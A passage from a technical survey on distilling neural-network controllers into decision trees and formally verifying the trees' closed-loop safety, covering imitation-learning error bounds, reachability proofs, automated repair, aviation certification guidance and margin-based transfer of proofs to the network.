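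*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) gives a general bound of the second type for continuous time. The distance between the copy's run and the expert's at time t is at most the action error on the expert's trajectory times a factor proportional to e^(βt) - 1, where β depends on the environment's dynamics. If β is positive, this factor grows exponentially with time.

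One might hope that this growth happens only in unstable systems, such as the running example without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can also happen in very stable ones. Their notion of stability compares two runs of a system that have different starts and different inputs:

|xₜ₊₁ - x'ₜ₊₁| ≤ Cρᵗ |x₁ - x'₁| + the sum over k = 1 to t of Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ |uₖ - u'ₖ|

Here C is a constant and ρ is less than 1, so the effect of any difference decays exponentially. The network's loop in the running example meets this condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.3. Without control, the system doesn't meet it, because differences grow by a factor of 1.5 per step.

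The main theorem has these assumptions:

- The learning algorithm receives n runs of the expert and nothing else. It can't query the expert at other states, run its copy in the system, or look up the dynamics.
- The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and the system is stable in the above sense both without control and with the expert in control.
- The copy is a simple policy, meaning a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise whose distribution is the same in every state.

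Under these assumptions, there is a family of systems in which an algorithm can achieve a very small error ε on the expert's states. But any algorithm that returns simple policies has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε on some system in the family, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. For H = 200, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. The theorem covers every way of using the demonstrations, including methods that first infer a reward function from them.

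If the system may be unstable without control, the factor rises to 2ᴴ, and it then applies to every kind of policy, including trees. But this version requires H to be at most half of e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables, so a horizon of 200 steps requires at least 48 state variables. It therefore does not cover a four-variable system like the cart and pole. The theorem for stable systems needs only three variables.

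Both are worst-case results. They show that some systems behave this badly, without showing that most do.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce identical data but need different controllers. In one instance of the construction, the state has two parts, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
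| System A | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | -0.75x + v | -1.5x - 0.75y | 0.75x |
| System B | -0.875x + 0.75y + u | v | 0.875x - 0.75y | 0 |

Both systems settle at 0 without any control. In system A, x would grow if y did not affect it, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x down. Each expert brings its own system to 0 in one step.

Suppose that every demonstration starts with x = 0. Then both experts output u = -0.75y and v = 0, and both systems go to 0. The data are the same, so no algorithm can work out which system it is dealing with. A linear copy that fits these data has the form u = ax - 0.75y and v = bx, where the data put no constraint on a or b. Putting this copy into the two systems gives

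System A: next x = (1.5 + a)x

System B: next x = (a - 0.875)x

The copy cancels the term 0.75y, which kept x under control in system A, just as the expert does. Now x shrinks in system A only if a is between -2.5 and -0.5, and in system B only if a is between -0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, a = -0.3125, makes x grow by a factor of 1.1875 per step in both systems. If an algorithm sets a to 0 for lack of data, x grows by a factor of 1.5 per step in system A, as with the one-leaf tree in the running example.

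The copy can be accurate on the data or safe in both systems, but not both. Always outputting zero would be safe in both, but it would contradict the demonstrations, in which the experts act on y.

This growth only matters if something first moves x away from 0. In the full construction, half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action cancels an irregular function that takes many examples to learn. The copy learns this function only approximately, so its error at the first step leaves x slightly away from 0. The smoothness assumption is needed because a smooth copy is almost linear near 0, so the calculation above nearly holds for it.

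Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary imitation policies on this construction. As training went on, the error on held-out expert data fell, but the policies performed worse when run, so choosing among the saved policies by held-out accuracy would have meant picking a worse one. Random actions and zero actions did better over time than the learned policies, because the system settles on its own without control.

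### Policies and data that escape the lower bound

The theorem for stable systems stops applying if the copy is allowed to be less simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose next state is either 1.5x + u or -1.5x + u (to use the running example's number), with the sign unknown. A smooth function of x fails for one of the signs, but there are several ways around this:

- A controller that alternates between u = -1.5x and u = 1.5x hits the right one within two steps, and the state is then exactly 0 and stays there. This requires a clock.
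- A controller that picks one of the two actions at random in each step also reaches 0 sooner or later. In the meantime, a run of wrong guesses can make the state large.
- A controller can divide the states into bands by size and use -1.5x in one band and 1.5x in the next. A wrong action triples the state, which soon pushes it into a band where the action is right. This controller is deterministic and depends only on the state, but it jumps more and more often near 0.

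A tree with linear functions at its leaves could represent a finite number of such bands. The theorem for simple policies doesn't cover trees with more than one leaf, because they aren't smooth. But jumps help only if they are in the right places. CART puts its thresholds where they help fit the expert's actions, and nothing in the demonstrations would lead it to build these bands.

Cao and Xie studied copies that choose from a finite set of actions, as a tree with constant leaves does. They prove that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the rounded expert's action probabilities change gradually from state to state. A deterministic network doesn't meet the strict form of the second condition, because its rounded action switches abruptly at some states. A relaxed form ignores jumps below a chosen size. They also show that a rounding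 scheme can have a small average error on the expert's states and still make the copy perform much worse than the expert. Rounding to evenly spaced actions is safer, because it limits the error at every action.

Better data also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation works, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, if the expert's states are spread out enough at every step. This theorem also requires a smooth copy, so it doesn't apply directly to trees. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gets the spread by adding noise to the expert's actions in some runs. In the running example, noise of 0.01 at state 0 moves the state to 0.01, where the network outputs -0.012. The data then contain a correction, which the one-leaf tree's data lacked.

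This noise provably prevents exponential growth even if the system is unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilizes it. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, noise did about as well as iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than noise because its early copies ran so badly that they collected poor data.

Their other method is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and executes them all before it looks at the state again. This gives errors in the copy's reactions to the state fewer chances to feed back into the system. They prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) has a weaker result in its own setting, where errors can grow as 2ᴴ for ordinary policies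 and as (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. With k = 8 and H = 200, chunking reduces the growth from about 10⁶⁰ to about 10²⁴, which is still too large for a safety guarantee. A policy that acts on an older state gets the same reduction without chunking.

Chunking is a poor fit for the running example. A disturbance grows by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, over eight steps without feedback. A disturbance of 0.1 at the start of a chunk would take the state out of the safe set before the controller could react.

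### What changes when engineers can query the network

Distillation is an easier problem than the one in these theorems because engineers have the network and can query its action at any state, including states that it would never visit. In the two-system example, one query at x = 1 and y = 0 is enough to tell the two experts apart. The expert for system A outputs u = -1.5 and v = 0.75, while the expert for system B outputs u = 0.875 and v = 0.

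Engineers can also compute the network's slope, meaning how fast its action changes with the state. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* trains the copy to match the expert's slopes as well as its actions, and derives a tighter error bound for the copy. In the running example, the slope at 0 is -1.2, so a leaf with a linear function could learn u = -1.2x from the one state in the data. A tree with constant leaves can't use this information, because its slope is 0 within every leaf. In general, the slope at 0 describes the network only near 0, so it wouldn't reveal a spike at 0.9.

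Running the copy and querying the network at the states the copy reaches, as DAgger does, helps with continuous actions too. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a controller that stabilises a plasma. Errors grow exponentially if the copy learns only from the expert's runs. If training keeps the error small on the copy's own runs, they grow at most polynomially over a long but limited time. The proof has to deal with the same gap as a safety proof, because the training loss limits an average error over space but the dynamics respond to the largest error at any point. The theorem assumes that the control field can't change too fast from place to place, so it can't have a high, narrow spike while its average stays small. This assumption fails for trees, because their outputs jump at their thresholds.

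Engineers who verify a tree usually have a model of the dynamics, since the proof requires one. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their lower bound depends on the dynamics being unknown. An algorithm given the dynamics could consider only copies that make the system stable, which would prevent the exponential growth. In the two-system example, it would be given system A and would choose a between -2.5 and -0.5. Verifying the tree can similarly rule out copies that fail to stabilize the system. The one-leaf tree in the running example fails the invariant set test whatever its fidelity, since it maps [-1, 1] to [-1.5, 1.5].

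So the lower bounds apply to a common but poor way of distilling a network, in which an engineer records its runs, fits a tree to them, and reports the tree's accuracy on held-out runs. This method neither queries the network nor uses the dynamics. The bounds don't show that distillation in general is hopeless. A model of the dynamics removes only part of the uncertainty if it is itself an estimate, as the model of the neighbouring drones' behaviour was for Farooq and Iqbal.

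Any finite set of queries also leaves states between them unchecked, so a claim about every state needs a worst-case bound on the action gap, which engineers have to compute from the network itself. Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, a tree with constant leaves may not follow the network's path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the copy is smooth and its closed loop is stable in the sense above, its extra cost is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states. Neither tree in the running example meets these conditions. Within a leaf box the action is constant, so the distance between two nearby states grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, just as it would without control. Under the three-leaf tree, runs that start at 0.1 and 0.101 are five times as far apart after four steps. No tree with constant leaves can remove this growth from an unstable system, however closely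 it imitates the network, but both trees still keep the state in the safe set forever.

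## Deploying the verified tree instead of the network

If the tree is the controller that runs, a proof about the tree is all the safety claim needs. The engineer trains the network, copies it into a tree, proves the tree safe and installs the tree. The network stays behind as a teacher, and nobody has to show that it is safe. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the claim: the starting states, the safe set, the length of time and the model of the system.
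2. Distil the network into a tree.
3. Verify the tree's closed loop against the claim.
4. If the verifier returns a counterexample, simulate the tree from that state. If the tree really fails, repair it by hand or retrain it. If it doesn't fail, the verifier's approximations caused the alarm, and a more precise run may succeed.
5. Verify the repaired tree again for all the starting states. A new threshold changes the action in a whole region, so a repair for one start can cause a failure from another.
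6. Deploy exactly the tree that passed.

Neither the claim nor the proof involves fidelity. In the running example, two trees with a fidelity of zero keep the system safe forever, while the one-leaf tree loses control despite a fidelity of 97% or more. Resemblance to the network still helps in step 2, because a tree that copies a good controller is more likely to perform well. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as finding the program closest to the network among those that a verifier can prove safe.

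Adding counterexamples to the training data in step 4 helps only if the network acts well in those states, because DAgger and VIPER label every state with the network's action. Bastani and colleagues could have relied on the network's labels for toy Pong, where the network did not share the tree's failure. If the network fails from the same state, the tree needs another source of correct actions, such as a reward signal.

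A tree policy doesn't need a neural network as its teacher. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a direct search for good tree policies and points out that imitation needs an accurate policy to imitate, which may be hard to get.

### Writing the closed loop as a formula

Step 3 can go to a general-purpose solver. Under the three-leaf tree of the running example, the state x and next state x′ satisfy this formula:

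(x > 1/3 and x′ = 1.5x - 1) or (-1/3 ≤ x ≤ 1/3 and x′ = 1.5x) or (x < -1/3 and x′ = 1.5x + 1)

As in the toy Pong proof, the solver searches for a counterexample, here an x in [-1, 1] whose x′ falls outside that interval. It finds none, since x′ stays within [-0.5, 0.5] in all three cases. For a claim about ten steps, the engineer writes ten copies of the formula and uses the next state from each copy as the current state in the following one. This works whenever the dynamics are linear within each piece.

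The encoding itself can contain mistakes. Bastani and colleagues print a formula with one statement for each piece, of the form "if the state is in this piece, the next state is that", and join the statements with "or" when they should use "and". A statement is automatically true when the state is outside its piece, so the printed formula is true for any next state. This is presumably a misprint, because a solver given the printed formula would report false counterexamples and never a proof.

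Bastani and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to move a cart to the right while keeping its pole up. A tree with a single threshold and two leaves matched the network's perfect reward of 200. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof, which covers 10 of the 200 steps in an episode and does not account for the error of its linear approximation of the dynamics. Bastani and colleagues suggest accounting for this error by enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds.

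### Pushing sets of states through the leaf boxes

The other common method computes the reachable set step by step, splitting it at the tree's thresholds. It handles nonlinear dynamics better because it can enclose the true next states in a slightly larger set.

It can also cover the time between steps. A digital controller reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading, while the system keeps moving. A drone could leave its permitted corridor between two readings and be back inside for the second. A proof that looks only at the readings would miss this. (The running example has no such problem if it comes from a linear system with one variable, because under a constant action the state of such a system moves in one direction only.)

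Schilling and colleagues handle the time between readings as follows:

1. Take a set of states and the action that the tree gives them. Compute an enclosure of everywhere the system can go during one control period, and a second enclosure of where it can be at the end.
2. Check the first enclosure against the unsafe states.
3. Send the second enclosure down the tree. If it lies entirely on one side of a threshold, it follows that branch. If it straddles the threshold, cut it in two and follow both.
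4. Repeat from step 1 with each piece and its new action.

Their enclosures are Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in time and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. They proved claims about five trees distilled from networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | Claim | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with six state variables | 177 | Reaches the end of its corridor without leaving it, within 30 control periods | 84 s |
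| Cart and pole | 5 | The pole's angle never exceeds 0.06, for all time | 15 s |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up | 7 | The free end reaches the goal height | 101 s |
| Acrobot | 9 | The same | 113 s |
| Mountain car, which has to rock its way up a hill | 9 | Reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s |

These times are averages over ten runs on a laptop. Elsewhere in the paper, Schilling and colleagues report longer times for some systems, up to 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. A general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches got stuck on the same cart-pole problem in the fifth of 25 control periods, when it first had to cut a set. The tool didn't use the fact that the thresholds matter only at the readings and that most sets follow a single branch.

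The quadrotor is a rare case where other researchers had already verified the network that this tree copies. They had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and spend between 10 and 59 minutes on each. Since both controllers had safety proofs, the tree's advantage was that its proof was faster and didn't require dividing the starting states.

Schilling and colleagues tried the method on a cart and pole that starts with the pole hanging down, but could not verify it. The mountain-car result covers only some of the benchmark's usual starting positions. König and colleagues put the share covered by earlier proofs for this system, including this one, at 15–30%.

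### Proofs for unlimited time

Reachable sets can give a proof for all time if they stop producing new states. Suppose the three-leaf tree starts anywhere in [0.1, 0.2]. The next two sets are [0.15, 0.3] and [0.225, 0.45]. The second straddles the threshold at 1/3, so the third has two parts, from about -0.5 to -0.325 and from 0.3375 to 0.5. The fourth consists of [-0.5, -0.25] and [0.25, 0.5], and so does the fifth. Every later set is therefore the same, and the loop stays within [-0.5, 0.5] forever.

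This is how Schilling and colleagues proved their cart-pole claim for all time. When the calculation uses enclosures instead of exact sets, an old enclosure must contain the new set, and the calculation must also have followed every state in the old enclosure forward, including any that the system can't reach. Their method does this.

Another approach sorts the states into a few classes and checks which class can lead to which. Three classes are enough for the three-leaf tree: |x| at most 0.5, |x| between 0.5 and 1, and |x| above 1. The first class leads only to itself and the second leads only to the first, so a run that starts in either never reaches the third. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies this idea to controllers that add up the outputs of many trees, using a solver built for such sums. It is hard to find classes that are fine enough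 for the proof and few enough to check.

Zhu and colleagues search for an invariant set directly. One of their systems is a pendulum that has to stay upright. It starts with its angle and angular velocity within 20 degrees of zero, and neither may reach 90. Their program, a linear function rather than a tree, outputs -12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. A solver then looks for a polynomial E, a function of the state, with three properties:

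- E is above zero at every unsafe state.
- E is at most zero at every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

If such an E exists, the states where E is at most zero form an invariant set that contains all the initial states and no unsafe state. If the search fails, a counterexample leads to a new program, as in step 4 of the procedure.

The last property is stricter than safety requires, and trees with constant actions can violate it. Safety only requires that E stay at or below zero once it is there. In the running example, the natural candidate E(x) = x² - 1 works for the controller u = -1.2x, because the state shrinks at every step. Under the three-leaf tree, the state can go from 0.1 to 0.15, so E rises from -0.99 to -0.9775 and the check fails, even though [-1, 1] is invariant. The stricter property is popular because it makes the search for E an easier kind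 of optimization problem.

Stability proofs use a similar function, called a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in some region, and always decreasing along the system's path, so the state has to end up at the goal. Bastani and colleagues looked for one for their stable cart-pole tree, which has three nodes and a linear function at each of its two leaves. This tree copies a model-based controller instead of the network. A standard optimization method took 3.9 seconds to compute the region where the Lyapunov function meets these conditions. Checking the region point by point took more than ten minutes and covered about 10⁻¹⁵ of its volume.

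Bastani and colleagues' argument has a small gap. V describes the system only while the leaf that contains the goal is in control, so they take the region where V works and keep the part inside that leaf's box. But a path can leave the box on its way to the goal, and then another leaf takes over. The argument needs a region bounded by a constant value of V that fits entirely inside the box, because no path can leave such a region.

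### Robustness queries in Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Atari version of Pong, so they couldn't make any claim about the closed loop. They checked only the tree, computing how far every state variable can move from a given state before the tree's action changes. This is easy to compute for a tree. The solver finds the distance from the state to the box of each leaf with a different action and returns the smallest. In the running example, the three-leaf tree outputs -1 at x = 0.5, and the nearest box with another action begins 1/6 away.

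"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" computed the distance from each of five random states to the nearest state where the controller's action changes. For VIPER's 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The paper then did the same for a neural network using Reluplex, a leading neural network verifier at the time. Four states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. The tree's distances were also more precise, to within 0.00001 instead of 0.1.

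Bastani and colleagues trained the network in this comparison separately on the seven state variables, whereas the tree's teacher read the game's images. The computation for the tree could have been even faster. They solved a small optimization problem for each of the 385 leaves in the 769-node binary tree, but finding the distance from a point to a leaf box takes only a few subtractions.

Network verifiers have also improved since 2018. Marabou, which Marzari and colleagues list as an extension of Reluplex, can both prove such properties and find violations. α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output between linear functions and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem by input region or neuron state. Marzari and colleagues consider checking single decisions the most mature area of policy verification. The 2018 timings are therefore a poor guide to the current gap in verification time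 between trees and networks.

The result has limited value for safety. It shows that small measurement errors won't change the tree's move at five states, but the move could still be bad.

### Repairing trees automatically

Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong controller by hand, adding a node after studying the counterexample. König and colleagues' system, VESPA, automates the loop of verification and repair. It accepts any tree with thresholds on single variables. The trees in its main experiments were trained directly on reward rather than distilled from a network, and had a depth of 7.

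When the verifier finds a box of states that leaves the safe set, VESPA traces the box back through the actions that led to it, for ten steps in the cart and pole task. Retraining from the box itself would be useless because the failure has already happened. VESPA then retrains the tree by reinforcement learning, starting half of the practice runs in these earlier regions and half in the normal starting states. The new tree replaces the old one only if its proof covers at least as many steps or, for the mountain car, a larger share of the starting positions.

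König and colleagues compared this with the same loop when all practice runs start from the normal states:

| | Cart and pole | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For 200 steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on the track | The car reaches the goal within 200 steps |
| Runs of each method | 48 | 60 |
| Before repair | Proved for 63.8 steps on average | Proved for 55.7% of the starting range on average |
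| After repair | Proved for at least 92.7 steps on average | Full proof in 53 runs |
| Without counterexamples | Proved for at least 85.2 steps on average | Full proof in 46 runs |
| Average reward before and after repair | 496 and 423 | 84 and 92 |

The procedure succeeded on the mountain car, where the proofs cover every usual starting position. The counterexamples made a modest difference there, since ordinary retraining with a verifier checking the results also produced a full proof in most runs. On the cart and pole, the counterexamples mainly saved time, as two rounds with them took the proof about as far as ten without them.

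The verifier did not prove any cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the average numbers of proved steps are lower bounds. The number of proved steps also depends on the precision of the calculation. When König and colleagues split the part of the starting states that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, every box passed that step in 16 of 21 cases. A tree with 60 proved steps therefore doesn't necessarily fail at step 61.

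Some trees fail, though, including distilled ones. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees from a network, with between 2 and 128 leaves. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and a search of 100 million random starts found real failures in 20 of them. One of these trees had an almost perfect average reward and failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss these failures about 99.99% of the time.

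They also verified six trees with nearly perfect rewards, three of them from VIPER, and proved all six safe for ten steps. At least two of the six fail before step 200. So a ten-step proof like that of Bastani and colleagues can be correct but give little assurance about a whole episode. The tree Bastani and colleagues verified had a slightly different task, so these failures don't show that it fails too.

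### The cost of using a tree

The repaired cart-pole trees lost about 15% of their average reward. König and colleagues suspect this is because the practice runs stopped after 200 steps, while the reward is measured over 500. The median fell only from about 500 to 492, so a minority of trees accounts for most of the loss.

Harder tasks need larger trees. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes (4,879 leaves). It scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, about 4% less, and they report no safety proof for it. In Atari Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and one with 769 nodes scored 21. An engineer who accepts a slightly worse controller may therefore get one that is much easier to verify. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that distilled controllers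 typically perform worse than the full network.

An engineer can easily measure a loss of reward by running both controllers. The lack of a proof is a bigger problem. If nobody can verify the tree for the robot, replacing the network makes the controller slightly worse without strengthening the safety claim.

### What the proof leaves open

A closed-loop proof relies on a model of the system, and the model can be wrong. Proving the claim for a range of models reduces this risk. In the running example, the three-leaf tree keeps [-1, 1] invariant for every growth factor from 0 to 2, not just 1.5. With a factor of 1.5, it also tolerates a motor that delivers anything from 50% to 150% of the commanded action. Someone still has to show that the real system lies within those ranges. The pendulum of Zhu and colleagues and the stability proof for the cart and pole both use polynomial approximations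 of the true equations, and the proof has to cover the approximation error unless it is negligible.

The proof also assumes that the tree receives the true state, but real controllers receive measurements. Suppose the three-leaf tree's measurement error is at most d. If the tree outputs 0, the true state is within 1/3 + d of zero, and the next state is within 0.5 + 1.5d of zero. If it outputs -1, the true state is at least 1/3 - d, and the next state is at least -0.5 - 1.5d. Both next states are safe as long as d is at most 1/3. Most published proofs for trees don't account for measurement error. Schilling and colleagues also assume that the tree's answer arrives instantly, which is nearly true for a tree of depth 10 but ignores any delay in the sensors and motors.

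A computer can't store the threshold 1/3 exactly in binary, so the compiled tree will send a few states to the neighbouring leaf. This is harmless in the running example, where any threshold between 0 and 2/3 would be safe, but it could matter in a tree where one of the two actions at a threshold is unsafe. König and colleagues round every bound outwards in their calculations so that their proofs include rounding errors. They saw the need for this when removing redundant nodes from a tree slightly changed the number of steps they could prove, because rounding near the thresholds depends on how the tree is laid out. A proof about the tree's mathematical description still needs a check that the compiler produced the same function.

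The proof does not cover states outside the verified set. The three-leaf tree's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude. From x = 1.5 the tree brings the state back, through 1.25 to 0.875, but at x = 2 the state stays at 2 forever, and from 2.1 it grows without limit. The network N(x) = -1.2x would bring the state back from any of these. The verified tree therefore handles an unexpected push worse than the network does, and the designer needs to decide what the system should do when the state is outside the set. One option, which Zhu and colleagues built, is to keep the network in control and use a verified program only as a fallback.

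### What aviation guidance asks of a converted model

A tree distilled from a network is a model converted after training, and aviation authorities are still writing the rules for machine learning of any kind. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and prepares for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A separate concept paper from June 2026, which is not a regulation, adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

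EASA's guidance treats the deployed model as something to verify separately. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process in which the developer trains a model and verifies the learning process, then implements the model and verifies the implemented version, called the inference model. EASA's later guidance also lists implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model as separate steps. Evidence about the network before conversion would therefore not be enough for the tree.

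The names of these steps don't make clear whether distillation counts as implementation or training. If it is implementation, the network is the trained model, and an assessor can reasonably ask how closely the tree matches it, which is the question this procedure is meant to avoid. If it is training, the tree is the trained model and the network is only a source of training data. An applicant who wants to rely on a closed-loop proof of the tree would do well to argue from the start that distillation is training.

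SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are jointly preparing an industry standard with a narrower scope, ARP6983/ED-324. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn by supervised training and don't change in service. It also excludes any function above level C on the scale that grades software by the harm its failure could do, where A is the most severe. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue.

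On a plain reading, distillation could bring a controller into scope. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which the first issue doesn't cover, but CART fits the tree to labelled examples, which is supervised learning. An authority might object that the labels come from a network outside the scope, and the presentation has no rule for that case. Either way, the limit at level C would exclude a flight controller whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

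Another route would be to present the tree as ordinary software. This is hard for machine learning in general because, as SAE International and EUROCAE explain, engineers can trace conventional code to the requirements it serves, but not a design that a machine developed from data. An engineer could write down a reason for every threshold in a tree with three leaves, but that isn't realistic for the trees with about 1,800 leaves that Farooq and Iqbal distilled for their drones. A closed-loop proof shows that the whole tree meets a requirement, but it doesn't explain what any single threshold is for.

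None of this is final, because EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in October 2026. The presentation had given June 2026 as the target for publication, but the page gave a due date of 31 December. The page also lists a study, scheduled for June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

### Extracted code for more powerful AI systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a much more ambitious version of this procedure in 2023. They want AI tools to extract what a powerful neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and supply a proof, checkable by a simple program, that the code meets a specification. Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) object that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the world model it assumes, and that no adequate model exists for many of the dangers people worry about most. Results with trees partly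 support both views. Extraction and proof work for small controllers with known equations. But VESPA's verifier ran out of memory before step 200 on the cart and pole, which has only four state variables and exact equations, and the tree for HalfCheetah has no proof.

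## Carrying the tree's proof over to the network with a margin

An engineer may want to keep the network in control because it performs better than any tree small enough to verify. The engineer can still use the tree's proof if it shows that the tree keeps the system safe even when each of its actions is off by up to ε. If the network's action never differs from the tree's by more than ε, the network acts like the tree with errors of at most ε, so the proof covers the network too.

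### The theorem and its proof

Let T be the tree, N the network, and I a set of states inside the safe set S. The theorem has two conditions:

1. f(x, T(x) + e) ∈ I for every x ∈ I and every error e with |e| ≤ ε.
2. |N(x) - T(x)| ≤ ε for every x ∈ I.

If both hold, a system that starts in I with the network in control stays in I forever, and therefore stays safe.

The proof is by induction over the steps. The starting state is in I. Suppose the state xₜ is in I, and let e = N(xₜ) - T(xₜ). By condition 2, e is at most ε in size. The next state under the network is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ)) = f(xₜ, T(xₜ) + e), which is in I by condition 1. The network therefore keeps the state in I at every step.

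The largest ε that satisfies condition 1 is the tree's margin on I. It depends on the tree, the dynamics and I, but not on the network. The smallest ε that satisfies condition 2 is the action gap on I, which depends on the two controllers but not on the dynamics. The theorem applies whenever the gap is no larger than the margin. Retraining the network therefore requires recalculating only the gap, and correcting the model of the system requires recalculating only the margin.

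Each step of the induction requires only that the current state is in I, which the previous step established. The argument is therefore not circular, even though it uses the bound on the gap at the states the network visits, and those states are in I only if the network behaves well. The engineer also chooses I before looking at any run of the network, and both conditions concern single steps from states in I, whether or not the network ever visits them.

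### Margins in the running example

For a state x in the safe set [-1, 1], the next state under the three-leaf tree with an action error e is 1.5x + T(x) + e. The part without e lies in [-0.5, 0.5], so the next state is safe for every e up to 0.5 in size. A larger error can push the state past 1, because the tree moves the state from 1 to 0.5. The three-leaf tree's margin is therefore 0.5. The five-leaf tree maps the safe set into [-0.3, 0.3], so its margin is 0.7.

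| Tree | Margin on [-1, 1] | Action gap to N(x) = -1.2x | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaves | 0.5 | 0.6, just above x = 1/3 | No |
| Five leaves | 0.7 | 0.48, just above x = 0.6 | Yes |

The five-leaf tree's proof carries over to the network, which confirms the earlier direct proof that the network keeps the system in [-1, 1] forever. The tree's proof doesn't carry over to the network with the spike between 0.900 and 0.901, because at 0.9 that network outputs 0.5 and the tree outputs -1.2, a difference of 1.7. The bound on the difference must hold at every state in I, so it covers the spike however narrow it is.

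The three-leaf tree fails the test even though the network is safe. Just above x = 1/3, the tree moves the state to -0.5 and the network moves it to 0.1. This difference of 0.6 is harmless because it is towards the middle. But the theorem uses only the size of the error, so it must also cover an error of 0.6 in the other direction, which would take the state to -1.1.

An engineer can repair the proof by tracking the sign of the difference and cutting the box from 1/3 to 1 in half. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the network's action is 0.2 to 0.6 above the tree's, so the next state is between -0.3 and 0.6. Between 2/3 and 1, the two actions are within 0.2 of each other, and the next state is between -0.2 and 0.7. The middle box needs no cutting, since 0.5 plus a gap of 0.4 is 0.9. But each cut uses more information about the network, and with fine enough cuts the calculation verifies the network directly,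 without any contribution from the tree.

### Where the bound has to hold

Bounding the gap only on the states that the tree reaches by itself does not guarantee that the network is safe. Suppose the system starts at 0 without any disturbance. The five-leaf tree outputs 0, so the state stays at 0. A network that outputs 0.5 everywhere differs from the tree by 0.5 at that state, which is less than the margin of 0.7. But the network moves the state to 0.5 and then to 1.25, which is outside the safe set. A check that covers only the tree's own states would miss the gap of 1.1 at 0.5, where the tree would output -0.6.

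For a claim about a limited number of steps, the bound has to hold on the inflated reachable sets, which contain every state that the tree could reach with errors of up to ε:

Q₀ = X₀, Qₖ₊₁ = { f(x, T(x) + e) : x ∈ Qₖ, |e| ≤ ε }

If Q₀ to Qₙ all lie inside S, and the gap is at most ε on Q₀ to Qₙ₋₁, the network is safe for n steps. The proof is the same induction, with the state at step k in Qₖ instead of I. The gap on Qₙ doesn't matter because the claim covers no steps after n. A verifier that pushes boxes of states through the leaves only needs to replace each leaf's action a with the interval from a - ε to a + ε. The boxes then grow faster and straddle more thresholds, so the verifier has more pieces to follow.

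The size of these sets and the ε that the engineer needs depend on each other. Suppose the system controlled by the five-leaf tree starts in [-0.1, 0.1]. Without errors it never leaves [-0.3, 0.3], where the largest gap to N is 0.36. With ε = 0.36, the inflated sets grow to [-0.51, 0.51] and then [-0.66, 0.66], where they stop. But these sets contain states above 0.6, where the gap reaches 0.48, so condition 2 fails. With ε = 0.48, the sets grow to [-0.63, 0.63] and then [-0.78, 0.78], where they stop. The largest gap on this last set is still 0.48, so both conditions hold with I = [-0.78, 0.78]. In another system, each increase in ε could bring in new states with a larger gap until the sets leave S and the method fails.

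The resulting proof is not tight. The network shrinks every state by 70% per step, but the theorem shows only that the state stays within 0.78 of 0.

### Turning the gap into an inflated disturbance

Many tools for finding invariant sets accept a disturbance on the state but not on the action. To use them, the engineer needs the sensitivity Lᵤ, the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action:

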